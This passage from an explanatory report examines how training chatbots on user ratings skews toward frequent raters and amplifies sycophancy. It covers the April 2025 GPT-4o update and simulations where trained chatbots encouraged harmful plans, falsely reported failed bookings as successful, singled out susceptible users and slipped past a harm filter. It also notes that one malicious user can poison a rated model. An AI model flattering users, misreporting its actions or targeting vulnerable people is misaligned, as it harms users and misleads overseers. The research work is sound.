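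Participation also varies with what people use a chatbot for. Hearts in Meta's data were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so someone who asks mainly about tax has little influence on a model trained on hearts. Language can matter too. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that a reward model scored English replies higher even when users wrote in Hindi, and that the chatbot often answered them in English. After the developers added more suitable training data, including extra preference comparisons, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75 to 1.5 percent. They could fix the problem because they noticed it and collected data specifically for those users.

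Unequal participation can also be deliberate. *LLM Hypnosis* reports that a single malicious user can cause lasting changes in a model trained on ratings.

### Estimating satisfaction from a few ratings

A company may also want to know how satisfied its users are overall. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, about 75 percent of the thumbs ratings were positive. The study warns that people who leave ratings are self-selected, and that the conversations they rate may differ from typical ones.

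If 75 percent of ratings are positive, the share of users who are satisfied could still be higher or lower than that. It could be 90 percent if dissatisfied users were three times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, or 60 percent if satisfied users were twice as likely as dissatisfied users to leave one.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, propose a way to estimate the true figure. Their method groups conversations by topic. For each topic, let *q* be the share of satisfied users, and let *r*₊ and *r*₋ be the chances that a satisfied or dissatisfied user leaves a rating. The company can observe two quantities:

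- thumbs-up per conversation = *q* × *r*₊
- thumbs-down per conversation = (1 − *q*) × *r*₋

Ratings alone cannot determine what share of users were satisfied, because the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings are also unknown. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 30 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. If satisfied users leave ratings 5 percent of the time and dissatisfied users 15 percent, then 600 users were satisfied and 400 were dissatisfied. If the rates are instead 10 percent and about 8.6 percent, then 300 were satisfied and 700 were dissatisfied.

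The method fills the gap by assuming that satisfied users leave a rating about 7 percent of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to leave one. Both figures are rough and have a wide margin. The method then estimates satisfaction for each topic and weights the topics by their share of all conversations, rated or not.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on a public dataset of model replies. They treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, which made 62.5 percent of the replies good, and simulated which replies would receive ratings. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating, the estimated share of good replies was 26 percent using the raw ratings and 55 percent after correction. Across all settings, from equal participation to a ratio of up to 30 to 1, the corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 percentage points and the raw estimate by 2.5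 to 43.

The correction can make the estimate worse. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave ratings, the raw average was off by only 2.5 points, while the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 because it assumed a bias that wasn't there. The method's 95 percent ranges included the true figure in all 50 repeated tests, but they were typically about 40 points wide. Ranges that wide can reveal that a raw average is badly misleading, but not whether a new version of a chatbot has satisfied a few percent more users. The tests involved no real users, and the program dropped about half of the replies because their prompts did not fit clearly into any topic.

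The method corrects an estimate of average satisfaction. It would not reveal a minority that is unhappy within every topic, and it does not change the reactions that a reward model learns from.

### How one reward combines conflicting preferences

Even if everyone reacted equally often, they would still disagree. The usual reward model gives each reply *y* a single score *r*(*y*). It assumes that the chance of a person preferring *y* to another reply *y*′ is

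σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around an opinion that everyone shares. When people want different things, fitting the model's scores combines their preferences much as an election would, but under a voting rule that nobody explicitly chose.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every reply, the model ranks replies by their Borda score. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the reply to a randomly chosen alternative.

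Suppose 60 percent of users rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to the other two replies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of users prefer A to it. The Borda rule favours replies that most people find acceptable, which protects the minority here because they like A least. Critics object that it can also favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

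Many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority vote, recording that A beats B and ignoring that 40 percent disagreed. A then wins both of its comparisons and gets the highest reward, which would have gone to another response without this seemingly technical step in preparing the data.

The outcome can also depend on how many versions of each reply users compare. If the data include three extra near-copies of A, and users are indifferent between the copies, A's average falls to 54 percent and B's falls to 52, so A wins. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. A chatbot that already tends to give answer A can therefore affect the reward for A by adding more versions of it to the comparison.

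Training on the reward can then turn a small lead into near-uniformity. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot gives each reply with a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) × e^(β*r*(*y*)),

where π₀ is its original probability and β sets how strongly training pursues the reward. Take the casual and formal styles, and suppose the chatbot originally used each half of the time. The reactions split 57 to 43 percent, which gives the casual style a reward advantage of ln(194/146) ≈ 0.28. With β at 1, the chatbot uses the casual style 57 percent of the time. With β at 10, it uses it 94 percent of the time, although its users as a whole were evenly divided. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme lack of variety that can result from combining different views into one target.

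Experiments confirm that training can amplify an imbalance of opinion. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues used survey questions that most members of one group answered differently from most members of another, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 11 mixtures of these answers, ranging from all one group's to all the other's. On questions covered in training, every model leaned further towards the better-represented group than its data did. On other questions, the models moved in the same direction but by less.

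The amount of amplification depended more on the training method than on the model. It was strong after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It was weaker when training ended with a method that scores several of the model's own answers against each other. Reasoning before answering also reduced it, although the models still favoured the better-represented group.

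An existing preference for one group could be hard to remove. Further training on a balanced mixture of answers restored equal agreement with both groups when the model learned by imitating the answers. With DPO, the same mixture barely changed the model, and a strongly one-sided model needed a clear majority of opposing answers before it agreed with both groups equally again. A company that has trained on unrepresentative feedback may therefore not undo the effect just by collecting representative feedback later. Liu and colleagues constructed their data from surveys, so the effects may differ in size when models are trained on real reactions.

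### Keeping more than one preference

One way to preserve disagreement among users is to predict a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single number. If half of users would rate a reply 9 out of 10 and the other half would rate it 1, its average score is 5, so the average doesn't distinguish it from a reply that everyone rates 5. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this approach, called distributional preference learning, along with methods that learn separate rewards for individuals or groups.

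A separate reward model for every user would need far more data than most people provide. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) therefore uses a small number of shared components. The reward for person *n* is

*r*ₙ(*y*) = *w*ₙ₁*V*₁(*y*) + *w*ₙ₂*V*₂(*y*) + … + *w*ₙ*ₖV*ₖ(*y*),

where the functions *V* are the same for everyone, and each person's weights *w* add up to 1. If one component rewards brevity and another rewards detail, a user who likes short answers might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The personalised reward models can then act as a jury in place of one averaged reward. This could help people who react rarely, because a few reactions may be enough to estimate their weights. People who never react would still be missing, unless others resemble them.

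Developers may also want a handful of models that together represent all their users. With five models, a natural aim would be for a minority of 20 percent to determine roughly one. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* defines several versions of this aim and finds that one version, based on comparisons between pairs of replies, is not always achievable. It can be guaranteed if preferences have a simple structure. For example, everyone might agree on the order of replies from most casual to most formal, with each person liking a reply less the further it is from their favourite.

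With any of these methods, someone still has to decide how much to protect a minority. Suppose one reply is worth 8 to the majority and 2 to a 20 percent minority, while another is worth 6 to everybody. The first has the higher average, 6.8 against 6, but the second is much better for the minority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* relates this to an old dispute over whether to maximise total welfare or protect minorities from harm.

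It can also be hard to tell whether a method has worked. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can match the overall distribution of opinions while systematically misrepresenting particular groups, and that one that adapts to a user's stated demographic group may be relying on stereotypes. The survey therefore recommends that researchers specify whose preferences define success.

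### Political sorting between chatbots

Separate models can also arise without planning if different groups choose different chatbots and each company trains on its own users' feedback. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this could become a self-reinforcing loop. Users would choose a chatbot partly for its politics, their feedback would move it further in that direction, and the growing difference between chatbots would attract an even more one-sided audience to each.

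The evidence for the first link came from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in a later one that paid people for accurate answers. Overall, 71 percent of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

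The researchers trained pairs of identical models on feedback from simulated users. In each pair, one model's users were 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other's were the reverse. The feedback covered 500 survey questions on which the parties differed most. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and 50 simulated users each picked the ones most and least popular with their party in real surveys. The researchers used DPO to train the models on these choices, then asked both models 160 new questions with large partisan differences.

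| Model | New questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

These percentages are averages over five training runs per model. In all 15 runs, the copy trained mainly on Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. This consistency is better evidence than the percentages, because two copies trained separately on the same mix of feedback would also have given some different answers by chance, and the study included no such pairs for comparison.

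The effect could extend to new subjects. When the researchers removed a whole area of policy, such as economics or foreign affairs, from the training questions, the two Qwen copies still gave different answers to 34 to 40 percent of questions in that area, depending on the wording of the prompt. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other two models.

Törnberg and colleagues designed the 90/10 split as a stress test, not an estimate of any chatbot's real audience. Their simulated users always followed their party's most popular view, whereas real Democrats and Republicans often disagree with others in their own party. The models were small by 2026 standards. Gentler training had much less effect, with answers differing on only 3.1 percent of the questions for Qwen and 3.8 percent for Mistral.

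In a further experiment, they replaced some of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | New questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

This test used an even smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and only one training run for each row. The steady decline convincingly shows that pooling feedback can work, but the exact percentages could easily change with another model or run. In a related test without pooling, more feedback from the same one-sided audience pushed the models further apart. The difference rose from 20.6 to 32.9 percent when the number of simulated users per question increased from 10 to 50.

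The researchers then simulated the whole loop with 5,000 users and four chatbots. Users' political positions ranged from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and they tended to choose a chatbot close to their own. In each round, a chatbot at position *z* moved to

*z* + η(*f* − *z*) − λ*z*,

where *f* is the average feedback from its users, η is how strongly it responds, and λ pulls it back towards neutral. In the main simulation, η was 0.05 and λ was 0.01. If a chatbot's audience stayed at an average of 0.32, the chatbot would gradually settle at

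0.05 × 0.32 / 0.06 ≈ 0.27.

If all the chatbots received the same pooled feedback, the distance between any two would be multiplied by 0.94 each round, as in the shrinking loop with *k* below 1, and would halve in about 11 rounds.

Without pooling, small initial differences between the chatbots grew, and chatbots that began slightly to one side usually stayed there. Randomly reassigning feedback between the chatbots largely prevented this, even though users chose between them in the same way. The differences also grew only if users cared enough about political fit and the chatbots responded strongly enough to feedback. Realistic values derived from the experiments fell on both sides of this threshold, so the simulation does not predict whether real chatbots will drift apart. The study also did not test whether people would notice the differences its own training produced and choose between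 chatbots accordingly.

One chatbot could also serve both parties by adapting to each user. The researchers trained Mistral and Qwen on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19 to 24 percent of new questions, compared with only 3 to 4 percent for Qwen. These results come from one run per model. Such adaptation might give people less reason to switch chatbots, but it could reproduce the political divide inside private conversations, where it would be harder to see.

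Pooling also has a drawback for minorities. It prevents a chatbot from following its own one-sided audience, but it gives every chatbot the same target, and an unweighted pool would still give the minority in the earlier example only 6 percent of the influence. Törnberg and colleagues argue that the public should be able to scrutinize the choice of whom to represent and how to combine their views. Pooling between rival companies would also be difficult because each has a commercial interest in keeping its data private and pleasing its existing users. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets and independent audits, which would not require companies to exchange raw user data.

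## Where user approval and user benefit part

Weighting and pooling can make feedback more representative, but a rating still records only what someone thought of a reply. People can approve of a reply that is wrong or harmful, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. People often prefer replies that support their existing views. They also rate a reply before they see its consequences, so someone may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encourages them to quit their job, months before their savings run out. And they can't see everything the system did. If a chatbot reports that it has booked a flight when the booking software returned an error, the user has no reason to complain until they learn that the booking failed.

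Training an AI system on user approval can make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### How a mild preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a chatbot more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Suppose a chatbot originally agrees with a certain false belief in 20 percent of its replies, and people prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 62 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that preference gives agreement a reward advantage of 0.5. If training pursues the reward with strength β, the share of replies that agree becomes

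0.2e^(0.5β) / (0.2e^(0.5β) + 0.8).

This is 29 percent when β is 1 and 75 percent when β is 5. In general, the share changes by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*,

where *p* is the original share, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of e^(β × reward) over agreeing and correcting replies, and *Z* is the average over all replies.

The term *p*(1 − *p*) gives a model with firm knowledge some protection. If the chatbot had originally agreed only 0.1 percent of the time, training with β = 5 would raise the share to just 1.2 percent. But the averages of e^(β × reward) depend heavily on the highest rewards. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 5 percent of the agreeing replies score 3 and the rest score 0. Corrections have the higher average reward, and light training (β = 0.5) makes agreement rarer. Stronger training (β = 2) makes agreement more common, because it favours the few agreeing replies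 that score 3.

Whether people prefer validating replies depends on who they are and what they are judging. In a study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly replies in three public datasets validated the user. The table shows how often people preferred the more validating reply minus how often they preferred the less validating one, in percentage points.

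| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference was weak, and much of it concerned claims where the user was right. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users voted on replies and clearly favoured validation of invalid moral claims. This contrast suggests that users' votes need more checking on questions where a chatbot ought to disagree. It does not prove that users are worse judges than annotators, because the datasets also differ in their topics and instructions.

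### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

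Training can reward flattery without anyone intending it to. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If approval has 10 percent of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.62. If approval has 50 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. With the same scores from each signal, the flattering reply wins whenever approval has more than 40 percent of the weight.

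The new reward was one of several suspected causes. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early view was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Its account gives no figures for the separate effects, so the episode does not isolate the effect of training on thumbs ratings.

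Later evidence makes the suspicion about memory more plausible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of unwarranted agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic and the profiles came directly before the message, so the effect of a real memory feature could be smaller. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the profile added 3.9 points.

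OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. In a live test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they mostly measured the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

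By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some versions early. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour would now block a release even if the live tests looked good.

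### What the companies have said since

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but did not explain the new method. It also said that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them.

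After its experiment with heart reactions, Meta limited thumbs-up predictions to a supporting role in its character chatbots. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared. It considers reducing sycophancy necessary but insufficient, because some users hand over their judgement and the chatbot complies. It therefore recommends user education and safeguards based on patterns across a user's conversations.

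### Repeated training on simulated approval

The GPT-4o episode lasted only a few days. Williams and colleagues used simulated users to test what might happen if a company kept training on approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the replies. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only these labels, not a choice between two replies to the same message. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

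| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encouraged it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking software fails | Falsely reported success, or discouraged the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Left out the risks and encouraged it |
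| Politics | Reveals a political opinion in a question | Strongly agreed, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and the researchers found similar ones in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In this first experiment, all the simulated users rewarded the harmful behaviour. Most real people probably would not do so in a therapy-style chat, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in that setting susceptible. Even when these users were 2 percent of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible users by the character traits in their background information. In one comparison, it gave opposite advice to two users with almost the same story, one described as gullible and the other as independent.

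Targeted harm of this kind is hard to find by sampling. If a chatbot misbehaves with 2 percent of users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 percent chance of seeing no sign of it (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Standard tests did not help much either, because the trained models often scored about the same as the original on two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared.

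### Why the safeguards sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding conventional safety examples to the training data. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up to 75 percent of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

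The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting success, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Like the false reports, this avoided the bad rating that would come from admitting an error, and the filter was less likely to catch it.

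Reading the chatbot's written reasoning offered little protection. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply.

### How realistic the simulation is

The simulation's most important assumption is that users reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues prompted the simulated users to do this, so the results show how such ratings affect training but not how many real people would give them. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly. A real chatbot is also rarely told that its user is gullible, although the targeting still occurred when the researchers left that information out.

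Real training also differs in that companies combine approval with other rewards and feedback can be sparse. Meta's users left a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so a chatbot would need far more conversations to learn what a small group rewards. But 2 percent of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people, so a large company may have little trouble getting enough data.

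The booking result is the easiest to apply to real products because it does not require vulnerable users. Anyone might thank a chatbot for a booking when they can't see the error message. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and others in which training on the judgements of real annotators made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. The therapy result is a serious warning about targeting, but the size of the effect in practice is unknown, and testing it directly would mean repeatedly exposing vulnerable people to harmful advice.

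### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

Researchers can more safely ask volunteers to rate sycophantic replies about everyday conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two such experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, 804 participants read about a dispute and imagined being the person whom an online community had judged to be at fault. They then read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

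| Sycophantic AI compared with the critical one | Written dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Intention to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief of having been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People gave better ratings to the sycophantic chatbot, which left them less willing to apologise or make amends, than to the other chatbot. They described the two as objective or fair about equally often, so many apparently did not notice that the sycophantic one was taking their side.

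The choice of comparison matters, though. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the 9 percent difference could therefore come from people's dislike of being condemned rather than a taste for flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. They found that a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

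### Ratings before and after users act

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic's researchers, examined 1.5 million of users' conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

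The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers compared the overall thumbs-up rate in this sample with the rates for conversations that had moderate or severe potential and for those that showed signs that the user had already been affected.

| What the conversation could distort | Potential only: approval | Signs of an actual effect: approval |
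|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

In a typical case of distorted action, someone sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say it had been a mistake. Anthropic concludes that people tend to like such conversations at the time but rate them poorly after acting on them.

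However, this comparison is between different conversations, since the study did not follow the same users over time. The researchers also used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify actual effects on values or actions, which partly explains the low ratings in those rows. The result for beliefs is more revealing. People who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it still gave the conversation a thumbs-up more often than average, presumably because they did not know the belief was false.

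The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best one. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies overall. So the reward model did not clearly favour disempowering replies, as users' ratings did, but it did little to discourage them.

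### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

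Throughout the study, participants found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one. But those who used it were less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral chatbot. They did not spend less time with other people, and the difference seems to come from comparing their friends with the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. The sycophantic chatbot did not measurably improve how well participants felt understood by others or their willingness to admit that they might be wrong.

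These effects are small, the measure of social satisfaction was exploratory, and the study found no difference in emotional well-being between the chatbots. Still, the study is the best evidence here that approval can stay high for weeks while a measure of benefit gets slightly worse.

In another experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which. When asked which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's personality is unlikely to solve the problem.

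### Where flattery stops working

More sycophancy does not always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy first while staying respectful, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic. They measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a user repeatedly pushed for a wrong one. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

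| Version | Correct under pressure | Respect, compared with the accurate version | Satisfaction, compared with the accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The most accurate version had the lowest ratings, but the two sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the baseline. The baseline was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time in tests where 50 percent would be neutral. In a second study, 198 people used the chatbots to improve their emails. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality between versions, so the most accurate version had no visible advantage to offset its lower ratings.

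Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they did not show that people prefer wrong answers. The accurate version may also have sounded colder. Their instructions changed both tone and agreement, so they could not tell which lowered the ratings.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) found a clearer limit to the appeal of flattery. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, followed by AI replies at five levels of validation: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell at the two highest levels. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again for the hyper-sycophantic replies.

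This curve helps reconcile the other results. Cheng and colleagues compared support with condemnation, the least popular end of the scale, while Naveed and Fain's baseline was already agreeable enough that more flattery added nothing. Ordinary users' dislike of obvious flattery may therefore limit how sycophantic a chatbot becomes when a company trains it on average approval.

That limit is only partial. Yu and Rau's participants read prepared replies about other people's problems, and someone in a real conflict may be less critical of praise. Flattery also puts people off only if they notice it, and a chatbot that quietly accepts a user's one-sided description of a quarrel may never sound excessive. And the average user's dislike of extreme validation does not protect the few who like it if the chatbot can recognise them, as in the therapy simulation.

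### Asking later and measuring outcomes

*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, treats sycophancy as a predictable result of short-term approval ratings. One remedy is to ask for a rating later, when the user knows how things turned out. A traveller who rated the booking chatbot after the trip would catch a false confirmation. The Claude data suggest that later ratings would also help with messages people regret sending. But they would help less with false beliefs, because people who still held those beliefs continued to approve. Later ratings would also miss the traveller whom the chatbot talked out of a trip, because they might never learn that the booking had failed.

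A later rating also gives the chatbot more time to influence the person who provides it. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on longer-term results improve. They tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was too unstable for this to be reassuring.

Companies could measure long-term outcomes directly, provided they choose the right ones. Return visits are a poor choice by themselves, because Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to the sycophantic AI. Measures such as social satisfaction or repaired relationships are closer to what matters, but they respond to many things besides a chatbot. The difference in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found was about 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect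 that small, a company would need roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390

people for each version of the chatbot. That is easy for a large company to arrange before a release. It is much harder to use the same measure as a training reward, since nobody can say which of a person's many conversations made the difference. Long-term outcomes are therefore more promising as a test of a finished model than as a replacement for thumbs ratings, at least for now.

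### Rewarding accuracy separately

Another remedy is to reward accuracy separately or penalise agreement with false claims. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the example with a reward advantage of 0.5, the company would subtract 0.5 from the reward of every agreeing reply. The chatbot would then still agree with the false belief 20 percent of the time, as it did before training, because the penalty does not remove existing sycophancy.

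It also requires someone to know when the user is wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would punish the chatbot for agreeing with users who are right. Automatic checks can catch many factual errors. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built to distinguish appropriate from inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human judges on 92 percent of 299 examples. But many personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner, have no correct answer to check against.

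Replacing user ratings with an AI judge can still train models to agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy. Some of the instructions rewarded replies that validated the user's views. Small models trained with the instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained to suppress the same qualities. The researchers had picked qualities likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen ones had mixed effects. Developers could avoid some of this inappropriate agreement by checking the instructions before training.

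Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend recruiting a more representative set of raters and rebalancing the data, so that approval counts for less where correction is needed. These changes would work well alongside a reward for accuracy. Either measure could fail if a later update reduced its weight, as OpenAI believes happened to its primary reward signal in April 2025.

A company that rewards accuracy may have to accept lower ratings, but it might recover some of the loss by giving its chatbot a warmer tone, which is much easier than changing what people like to hear. Using written disputes, Cheng and colleagues tested supportive and critical replies, each in a friendly style and a more machine-like one. Participants were more willing to reuse the chatbot after a supportive reply, but this advantage was 0.57 points smaller on a seven-point scale when both replies were friendly than when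 both were machine-like. That estimate is only just statistically significant.

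## Using data on inequality to correct a system over time

Developers have to measure a chatbot's sycophancy before they can reduce it. Similarly, a lender, employer or public agency can use records of inequality to measure the inequality its system should help correct, instead of training the system to reproduce it. One way to correct it is to replace a biased label, such as medical spending. Developers can also reweight training examples, set different thresholds for different groups, or direct resources to places that score badly on an index of deprivation.

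### Weights, thresholds and deprivation indices

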